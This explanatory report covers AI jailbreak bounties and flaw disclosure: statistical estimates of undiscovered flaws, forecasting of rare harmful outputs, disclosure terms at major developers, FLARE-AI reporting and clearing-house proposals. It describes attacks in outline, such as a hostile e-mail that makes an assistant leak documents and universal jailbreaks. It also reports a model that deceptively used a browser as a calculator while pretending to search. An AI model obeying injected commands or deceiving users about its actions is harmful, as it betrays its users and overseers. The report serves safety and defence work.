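For example, one team might find 20 flaws and a second team 15, with 5 found by both. The second team has then found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it has also found a quarter of all flaws, there are 60 in total. The two teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so another 30 would remain unfound.

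The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places. Suppose there are 60 flaws, but 30 of them concern everyday uses that neither team thinks to test. If the teams again find 20 and 15 flaws, all from the other 30, they will have about 10 in common. The formula then gives a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so the organiser would expect 5 more when 35 remain. Testers with similar training and tools are likely to produce this error, which makes a product look safer than it is. If the teams instead divide the work between them, their overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

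The estimate is also sensitive to chance. With 3 flaws in common instead of 5, it would be 100, and with 8 it would be about 38. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates.

A programme without separate teams can compare earlier and later reports. The method in *Crowdtesting* (2018) treats each new batch of reports as the second catch and all earlier reports as the first, with duplicates as the overlap. Testing stops when the estimated total equals the number of bugs already found. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them. No version can count flaws that no tester had any chance of finding.

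### The race against misuse

A total says nothing about timing. For any one flaw, suppose that well-meaning testers would find it at a rate of *a* per month and misusers at a rate of *b*. If the two groups search independently and their rates stay constant,

chance of a fix before misuse = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × exp(−*bF*),

where *F* is the repair time in months, including the time spent checking the report. The first part is the chance that a tester finds the flaw first. The second is the chance that no misuser finds it during the repair.

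Suppose testers find a flaw at a rate of 3 a month, misusers find it at a rate of 1 a month, and a repair takes half a month. Testers find the flaw first 75 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent of the time nobody then misuses it during the repair, so the chance of fixing it before any misuse is about 45 per cent. Doubling the testers' rate would raise that chance to 52 per cent, while halving the repair time would raise it to 58 per cent. Adding more testers could never raise it above 61 per cent. If the fix has to wait three months for the next model, the chance falls below 4 per cent. A company in this position should spend any additional money on engineers or temporary restrictions rather than prizes.

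The hardest number to obtain is *b*, because misusers don't report what they find. It is also unlikely to stay constant. If someone publishes the details before the repair is complete, as happened with Cline, misusers no longer need to find the flaw themselves.

Software vulnerabilities offer some evidence on how soon a second person finds the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its data were rediscovered. For Android and Chrome, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. Repairs may explain part of this, since they leave later searchers nothing to find. But people may also search the same place at the same time, for example after a new release. The risk of rediscovery in the weeks after a report would then be higher than a constant rate implies.

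### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Testers may try a few thousand prompts before release, while customers send billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to account for this difference by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour when the model answers the same prompt many times.

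A prompt that gets a safe answer once can still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer gave harmful help on 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, at least one gave harmful help on 74 per cent.

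Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a test set and study how the largest ones grow as the set gets bigger. Write *Q*(*n*) for the value that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For large *n* they expect

−log *Q*(*n*) = *K* × *n*⁻ᵍ,

where *K* and *g* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For illustration, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 causes a failure once in a million answers, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, the left side has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore cause a failure about once in 60 answers, even though testers who tried the first 1,000 once each would probably have seen none. Anthropic's *Forecasting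 rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

The researchers tested the method on computer-generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. The researchers' method also predicted more accurately how often a model would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 against 0.12 for the simpler method.

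A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests, so a forecast for billions of requests goes well beyond the evidence. Jones and colleagues assume that customers will send the same mix of prompts as the test set. They leave out attackers who adapt to the model's answers, as participants in most challenges do.

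The method could still use failed attempts, which challenges usually waste. An organiser could rerun a random sample of them hundreds of times each. If some occasionally worked, the organiser would learn, before anyone had claimed a prize, that the safeguards were close to failing.

### Cheaper estimates and realistic requests

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of samples this repetition requires. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary repetition. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate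 for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe.

Some methods of estimating rare behaviour require access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders lack for most commercial products. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and answers. They estimate the chance of a rare event by multiplying the chances of the more common steps that lead to it. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long one, and one in ten of those an extreme one, the chance of an extreme answer is one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. But they studied overlong and repetitive answers to artificial prompts, and they warn against reading their figures as rates that customers would experience.

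Methods that estimate failure rates from fewer samples can also mislead. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes mixing a model with a second one and extrapolating from the mixtures. One commenter objected that if the two models prefer different insults, the extrapolation will track the wrong word and greatly underestimate how common insults are.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI address the other weakness, the mix of requests. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the simulation had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. For prohibited content, the figure was 92 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.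 A bounty's old reports are a similar collection. They can show whether known attacks still work, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It also predicted that one form of deception, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulated and real systems. They accept that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Contests are better suited to finding such failures because testers look for them.

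Outsiders can also make these forecasts, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

### What a company would need to publish

Outsiders cannot make most of these estimates from the usual announcement of participants and prizes. They would need five sets of figures.

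| Figure | Useful detail | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | People who searched, including those who found nothing, and their hours | How likely a similar person is to succeed |
| Attempts | Successes and failures, by model version and type of task | An upper bound on the failure rate |
| Duplicates | Flaws that only one group found, and flaws that several found separately | The total number of flaws |
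| Kinds of flaw | How many kinds appeared once, twice and more often, with the rule for sorting them | The chance that the next report is new |
| Repair times | Days from report to confirmation and from confirmation to fix | The chance of a fix before misuse |

Some of these figures are easy to lose. A bounty normally records only the attempts that people choose to report, so the company has to log the others from the start, as the organisers did at DEF CON in 2024. If staff close duplicate reports without recording which flaw each one matches, they lose the evidence of overlap. A small payment or public credit for duplicates would encourage people to send them.

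Repair times can mislead if the company leaves out flaws it hasn't fixed yet. Suppose it fixes eight flaws in a week each and leaves two open for six months. The average for completed repairs is one week, but misusers have had half a year to exploit the other two flaws. The company should therefore also publish the age of every open report.

A company will find it harder to supply the rate at which misusers find flaws. It can estimate this from the dates when attacks matching a report first appear in its records, though it will miss any that its staff do not recognise. None of these counts reveals how an attack works, so the company could publish them even while the findings are under embargo.

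## Who learns of a finding, and when

When a company confirms a flaw, usually only the tester and a few employees know about it. Competitors, officials and customers could also use the information, but the tester may need the company's permission to tell them. If she is free to tell them, she often has to find each recipient herself and fill in a separate form for each.

### What each recipient can do

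Suppose the company behind the e-mail assistant has confirmed that a hostile message can make the assistant send out private documents. The repair team needs the most detail, including the exact message, the version of the assistant and the permissions it had. Engineers cannot test a repair, or a stopgap such as making customers approve every attachment, until they have these details.

A competitor needs nearly as much detail, because its engineers have to test the attack on their own product. The danger to the competitor's customers may grow after the first company fixes the flaw, since a thief who finds that the attack no longer works there can try it elsewhere.

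A government can protect people even if no developer fixes the flaw. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from a Washington think tank, suggests that if a jailbreak gives many people new help with cyberattacks, officials could strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target. It also lists ways to restrict the model, from a patch to a complete shutdown. Late notice leaves officials less time to prepare, but they may overreact if they hear of a finding before anyone has agreed how serious it is, as Anthropic believes they did with Fable 5. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards.

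Customers need the least detail. If they know the assistant can leak documents, they can withdraw its permission to send mail without seeing the hostile message. The wider public can use even a brief account to compare products or question a company's safety claims.

A company could warn its customers about a flaw within days and still share the method for exploiting it only with engineers. Many non-disclosure agreements don't make this distinction and cover both the flaw's existence and the method.

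### Why one flaw can affect many models

A universal jailbreak works on many requests, but not necessarily on many models. Whether a flaw affects several models depends on what they have in common. Longpre and colleagues say flaws can spread through connections to another company's model, further training of an existing model, or shared training data.

An assistant that a travel company builds on another developer's model will probably inherit that model's weaknesses. A developer who downloads a model and trains it further may not remove the original's weaknesses. Even developers who share no code may train on much of the same text and teach their models to follow instructions in similar ways. Their assistants could then make the same mistake of obeying a command inside a message.

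The best evidence that different developers' models share flaws comes from Gray Swan's contests, where attacks on one developer's model often worked on others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. But models differ a great deal, so a report about one gives other developers a reason to test their own models but doesn't prove that those models have the flaw.

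Knowing whom to warn is harder with AI models than with ordinary software. When a bug is in shared code, engineers can look up which products contain that code. But somebody has to try a particular hostile message on each model to find out which ones will obey it.

### What current terms allow

| Programme | Who may report | Telling the public | Telling another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | The agreement covers all findings | No clear permission |
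| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No clear permission |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid | Allowed once the timing is coordinated | Allowed |
| Google, main bounty, reports from 1 December 2026 | Anyone | Google publishes reports that earn $10,000 or more, after a fix and a wait | The new rule does not address it |

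Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's agreement as covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In Anthropic's biology programme, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to identify other participants, describe the filters or give information about the models. Anthropic, however, may share or publish whatever participants submit, with no time limit, including jailbreaks that the participants themselves may not publish.

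These terms are a particular problem when several models share a flaw. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's programme suspects that her jailbreak also works on a model from OpenAI. Neither company's terms clearly permit her to tell the other, so she would be wise to ask Anthropic first. If Anthropic refuses or takes two months to answer, OpenAI's engineers can't start work on the flaw unless they hear of it some other way.

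Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, launched when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, has much more open terms. Anyone can send a report without signing an agreement. Testers may tell other affected companies, and they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Under its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic similarly supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the date.

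One reason to treat biology differently is that engineers can still patch software after details of an attack leak, but nobody can withdraw instructions for making a weapon. This justifies keeping the questions and the model's answers secret. It is a weaker reason to stop a tester from saying, a year later, that she found a universal jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it.

### Google's publication rule

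Under a new rule, Google will publish reports submitted to its main bounty from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, without the tester having to ask. It will wait until at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after it has issued the reward and notified the researcher. If Google fixes a flaw on 1 March and pays on 20 March, it could publish from 31 March. If it pays on 10 April, it could publish from 17 April.

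Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication, and Google will remove private information. It expects to publish the first reports in early 2027. Google already publishes all security vulnerabilities reported to its Chrome browser and ChromeOS programmes, after a suitable delay.

The waiting period starts only when Google has fixed the flaw, so this rule never requires publication of a flaw that Google leaves unfixed. That protects users from premature publication but puts no pressure on a slow repair team. As before, testers can arrange earlier publication with Google.

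The rule may have little effect on AI failures. Google's announcement leaves open whether the rule covers its separate reward programme for AI, and Google doesn't offer rewards for jailbreaks. The rule does show that a large company can make publication the default and still give people time to install a fix.

### The case for secrecy

Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a web page may be able to use it within minutes, on a model that millions of people can reach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons, which suggests that some people would use a published jailbreak to cause harm.

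A skilled reader may be able to reconstruct an attack from a description of how it works, even without the exact prompt. Announcing only that a flaw exists is also risky, because attackers then know the product is worth searching. At Cline, the attack came only eight days after the flaw became public, though the attacker may have found it independently.

It is therefore reasonable to keep a finding secret until the flaw is fixed, as long as someone is working on the fix. If nobody acts on the report, as happened at Cline, secrecy protects no one.

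### The case against indefinite secrecy

Once a company has fixed a flaw, publishing the method no longer gives attackers a way into that product. Publication could still endanger customers of a competitor with the same flaw, but that is a reason to warn the competitor, because its customers would otherwise remain exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

Other people may soon find the same flaw that a tester has found. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute's specialists are much better at this than most criminals, and they may have found something no other tester had seen. Still, when a strong team can find a serious flaw that quickly, a company can't safely assume that its tester is the only person who knows of one.

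Long confidentiality agreements also discourage some people from reporting findings to the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe testers who post jailbreaks on the social network X because they would otherwise have to keep their findings secret permanently. This denies the company the time for repairs that the agreement was meant to provide. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain.

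If every finding stays secret, the public cannot tell how many universal jailbreaks a company fixed last year or how long the fixes took.

### Middle terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep non-disclosure agreements but narrow them to cover the full prompts and the model's harmful answers. The tester could publish a general account of her work after a fix or once a reasonable period had passed. She could inform governments, and other developers whose models were affected, before then.

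Anthropic already follows a deadline when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* normally gives the software's maintainers 90 days before publication. If they don't respond to the first report within 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch is available before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the patch.

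Under the same terms, the tester of the e-mail assistant could report on 1 March, go to a coordinator on 31 March if the company had ignored her, and publish on 30 May if there was still no fix. If the company released a fix on 1 April, she would publish the full details around 16 May.

A fixed disclosure deadline suits AI less well when the fix has to wait for the next model. Publishing a working jailbreak on day 90 could cause the harm the tester wanted to prevent, but if missing the deadline never has consequences, the company can postpone the repair indefinitely. The tester could publish a warning on day 90 and the method only after the fix. Customers would learn that the assistant can leak documents and what to switch off, while a thief would still have to work out the attack.

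Anthropic may extend its deadlines for unusually complex repairs if it explains why. An AI developer could have the same flexibility, but someone else should judge the explanation, since the developer could call almost any change to a model complex.

### The 2025 coordination proposal

Better agreements would let testers warn more people, but testers would still have to know whom to warn. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and many co-authors, proposes a standard report for AI flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. It also asks developers to accept reports about many kinds of flaw and to protect people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would send each report to the parties affected and help decide when to tell the public.

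The standard report and the centre depend on each other. Without common fields for the model, version and evidence, a centre would spend much of its time converting reports from one company's format to another's. Testers also need the centre, because even with a standard report they would otherwise have to decide which of several dozen organisations should get it.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. Before designing its form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting forms run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Nine allowed some kind of public disclosure and eight involved coordination with other organisations, but only three let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's security bounty to 53 in one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

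Besides hidden channels, unclear scopes and inconsistent questions, the researchers found that the systems rarely passed reports on in a usable form. The systems also gave too little guidance on material that is illegal to possess even as evidence, such as sexual images of children. People who receive reports told the researchers that they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, yet only two of the forms included that question.

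Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI companies and 14 academics. Testers wanted a short form, and the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Security specialists also wanted the reports to work with their existing catalogues of software vulnerabilities.

The resulting form has eight steps, from classifying the problem to generating and sending the report. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting an accidental failure can skip those about attackers. Six fields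 are required, out of a maximum of about 30.

For the e-mail assistant, the tester would answer no, yes and no, then name the product and describe what she saw. The software would show her the company policies that the assistant might have violated and suggest where to send the report. She could download the report and handle the rest herself, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report uses a standard format that recipients' software can read. When a tester names an affected model, the software automatically adds the relevant developers and coordinators to the recipients.

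With FLARE-AI, four companies could receive a report on the same day. If someone instead contacted them one at a time, and waited two weeks for each to respond before approaching the next, the fourth would hear after six weeks.

But she has to know, or guess, that all four need it. If she has tested only one assistant, the automatic list won't show which competitors have the same flaw. The software also can't free her from a non-disclosure agreement or make anyone read what she sends. An automatic reply, like the one xAI sent Barton-Cooper, doesn't mean that anyone has read the report.

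The FLARE-AI reporting form came out in July 2026, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but there is little evidence of its use. In the consultations, security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and questions without an "unknown" option, which the developers then fixed. These trials show that people could use the form, but not that anyone repaired a flaw sooner because of it. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

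FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, so there is no single collection of unfixed flaws to steal, and testers keep control of their work. But the people running the system can't see when several people have reported the same flaw, remind a company that has not answered, or count how many reports led to repairs.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Its scope is deliberately narrow. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the aim is to connect the teams that work on the most serious risks without overwhelming them with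 reports they can't use.

The agreement covers jailbreaks, hostile inputs and tampering with training data. Members may use what they receive in nine ways, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, but the list does not include warning customers or the public. A flaw that leads a chatbot to give poor legal advice would probably be outside the agreement's scope, no matter how many companies' models had it.

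In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The May document again mentions concrete improvements. Neither document gives the number of flaws shared, how long sharing took or an example of a repair that followed. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), had already said that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

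It is therefore credible that members warn each other about some jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot tell whether they share most of the serious ones or only a few. The Forum could publish how many flaws members share each year and how long a company typically takes to tell the others after confirming one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the agreement, and yearly totals would not help an attacker.

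The Forum's membership also limits who learns of a finding. Its six members include most of the leading American developers but not SpaceXAI or the makers of many models that anyone can download. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and to explore doing so with governments.

The Forum has a serious argument for moving carefully. Companies share less if they fear that a candid report will bring a penalty, help a competitor or lead to a lawsuit, so the Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to regulators. A closed arrangement may well produce early warnings that a public one would not, but it also lets the companies decide among themselves what everyone else needs to know.

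### What a clearing house would add

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has been an independent coordinator for software vulnerabilities since 1988. It receives reports, works with all the affected companies on repairs and publishes advisories when fixes are available. It can delay publication with an embargo, but no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

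| | FLARE-AI | Forum agreement | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply a finding | Anyone | Member companies | Anyone |
| Who hears | Recipients the reporter approves | Other members | Affected companies, then the public |
| Who follows up | The reporter and the recipients | The companies | CERT/CC staff |

CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, and FLARE-AI can send reports to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would do more. It would verify submitters' identities, grade reports by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. During a limited embargo, it would help the developers share fixes. After the embargo, it would pay the tester, help them publish, and release figures on how often each model failed and how long the fixes took.

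CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, try variants on models from different companies, judge the risk and authorise publication. Testing across companies would let officials find out which models had the flaw, whereas FLARE-AI relies on the tester's guess.

The US government is already setting up a clearing house under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), and Anthropic has promised to take part. A summary by ANSI, the American standards body, describes the clearing house's purpose as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities (*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026), so a jailbreak that gets biological advice from a chatbot would not obviously belong there.

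### Funding and trust

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating AI companies pay for the clearing house's bounties. This is fair, since the companies benefit from the work, but a company might threaten to leave after an embarrassing report. Fixing fees several years in advance would weaken that threat. A government could instead pay the staff while the companies pay for the rewards, so that the people who grade reports do not depend on the companies for their salaries.

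Government funding may also make developers and testers reluctant to share findings. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so a Chinese or French developer might hesitate to send it details of an unfixed flaw. An American company might hesitate too, after seeing officials force Fable 5 offline over a finding whose severity was disputed. Testers might hesitate to report to any agency that can prosecute them.

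*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and compares systems run by regulators with those run by other public agencies. American pilots, for example, can report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them and cannot suspend their licences. An AI clearing house could likewise receive reports without being able to punish anyone, and pass findings to regulators only when its published rules required it.

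The clearing house would also have to keep secrets well. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of flaws would attract people who want to exploit them, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten companies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a report during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. The clearing house could first test the attack on all ten companies' models. If it worked on only three, sending the details to those three alone would reduce the chance of a leak from a company to about 6 per cent. The other seven would lose nothing by waiting for the public advisory.

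## Why companies disclose or withhold

A clearing house can pass on only the findings it receives, and companies mostly decide for themselves what to report and publish. Economists have studied similar decisions for decades, usually by firms that know more about a product than their customers do. Their best-known result implies that nearly all such firms will publish what they know even if no law requires it. Many AI companies don't, and the theory helps explain why.

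### How silence becomes bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981. In Milgrom's model, from *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

Imagine many competing e-mail assistants whose scores for resisting hostile messages are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. Each company knows its assistant's score and can prove it at no cost. It may withhold the score but can't lie about it. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

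If every company stayed silent, buyers would assume each had the average score, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would then gain by publishing its score. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too, which lowers the silent average to 0.125. This continues until every company with a score above 0 has a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students who can reveal or hide their grades.

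If AI companies behaved like this, compulsory disclosure would be unnecessary. But the survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* lists eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. The three that matter most for bounties are that publishing costs nothing, that sellers know the quality of their own products, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller stays silent.

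### The cost of publishing

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure is costly. Write *c* for the cost and *T* for the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing earns it *T* − *c*, while silence earns it the average score of the silent companies, so

*T* − *c* = average score below *T*.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score below the publishing threshold *T* is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*, where *c* is the cost of publishing. If publishing costs 0.1, companies that score below 0.2 stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1. A company that scores 0.3 publishes because it earns 0.2 after the cost, but one that scores 0.15 would earn only 0.05, so it stays silent and gets 0.1. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

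For an AI company, *c* includes the staff time needed to prepare a report, the risk that the report helps attackers, and any information the report gives competitors. Its value varies between findings. A company can publish the number of reported flaws it fixed last year with little effort or risk, but publishing a working jailbreak could cause serious harm.

Smith points out that companies would be better off if they could all commit never to publish. In the example, the average price is 0.5 whether or not anyone publishes, but four-fifths of the companies each pay 0.1 to publish, an average of 0.08 across the market. Each company publishes only because silence would make it look bad. This gives an industry a reason to prefer rules that keep everyone's findings confidential. Such rules hurt customers who would have used the findings to choose a safer product.

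### Doubt about what a company knows

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that every company knows its score. Some companies don't know theirs and can't prove that they don't. When a company discloses nothing, buyers then can't tell whether it is withholding a bad score or doesn't know its score.

Let *p* be the share of companies that know nothing. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the condition Smith derives simplifies to

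*T* = √*p*/(1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of companies don't know their scores, *T* is one-third and half of all companies stay silent. Half of those silent companies are uninformed, with an average score of 0.5, and the other half are hiding scores below *T*, which average one-sixth. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company at the combined average of one-third. A company that knows its score is 0.1 therefore earns more than three times as much by staying silent as it would by disclosing.

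A company that invites no reports benefits from buyers' uncertainty about whether it knows of any flaws. It can truthfully say that it knows of none, and buyers cannot easily distinguish it from a company that looked and found none. A company with a well-publicised bounty has a weaker excuse for silence. Buyers know that people have been searching, so if the company publishes nothing, they should suspect that the searchers found something. A non-disclosure agreement restores some of the uncertainty, because it prevents testers from revealing what they found.

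In Dye's model, companies lack information by chance, but an AI developer can choose to stay uninformed by not opening a reporting channel. Buyers who understood this would treat the missing channel as bad news. Unravelling would then start again at the earlier decision of whether to look for failures, with companies competing to show that they had looked.

### Audiences that misread the news

Buyers are probably not that sceptical. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player knew something and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and those who withheld information predicted this accurately on average. Buyers of AI products rarely get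 such feedback, since they may never learn what a company knew.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* notes that restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulations forced them to publish. Similarly, when a hospital publishes no ratings, patients may go on believing that their doctors are above average.

Reports from bounties are harder to interpret than restaurant hygiene scores. When Anthropic announced that four participants had passed every level of its 2025 challenge, a reader could take this as evidence of weak filters or of an unusually demanding test. A competitor that had run no challenge had no such result to explain. A company that looks harder for flaws loses sales if customers compare its 40 reported flaws with none at another company and don't ask how many people were looking.

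Customers also want different things. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives uncertainty about an audience's preferences as a reason to stay silent. A company that announces it has tightened its filters might reassure a hospital but annoy a programmer whose harmless requests keep getting blocked.

The theory also applies less well to dangerous misuse, because it assumes that buyers bear the consequences of poor quality. A customer whose e-mail assistant leaks her payslip has good reason to switch to a safer product. But the victims of a weapon built with a chatbot's help would mostly be strangers, and someone who uses the chatbot to write letters gains little from its resistance to biological jailbreaks. Even perfectly informed customers might not pay enough for that resistance to make companies publish.

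### When compulsory disclosure discourages testing

A government could require companies to publish everything they know about their products' risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain that this could backfire because a company that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them.

Suppose a company earns $10 million if buyers know that its product is safe, $4 million if they know that it is dangerous, and $6 million if they know that nobody has tested it. The company thinks both results equally likely. Under compulsory disclosure, it would earn an average of $7 million if it tested, $1 million more than if it didn't. Under voluntary disclosure, it could hide a bad result. A silent company would then earn, say, $5.5 million, because buyers would suspect that some silent companies were hiding bad results. Testing would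 bring in an average of $7.75 million, $2.25 million more than not testing. If a test costs $2 million, the company runs it only when disclosure is voluntary.

Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but lets companies hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. The case for voluntary disclosure is that when more companies test, more of them discover that their products are safe, and more customers buy products they would have wrongly avoided.

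The result also depends on who pays for harm. It holds when companies are not liable, and under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the standard of care correctly and that companies meet it, so no company is liable. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers then know they will be compensated and stop worrying about the risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. If customers can reduce the risk by using the product carefully, a strictly liable company has reason to publish even bad news, because informed customers take more care and the company pays less compensation.

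The model applies less well to bounties for two reasons. In the model, companies choose how carefully to make their products before they learn the test result, so a bad result never leads to repairs. Repair is the main purpose of a bounty, and it gives companies a reason to look for bad news under either rule. The model also measures the benefit of information by how it changes what people buy, whereas early warning depends on bad news in particular.

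The argument is a serious objection to forcing companies to publish every finding, especially if a company can avoid findings by closing its bounty. It is weaker against requiring confidential reports to a regulator, because customers would not see them and sales would not fall. It also no longer holds if the government can require testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a regulator who could control testing perfectly should also make disclosure compulsory.

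### What developers accept

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks. This was some progress from 2025, when a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had offered researchers early access to its models without announcing payment, and the institute found no such bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai.

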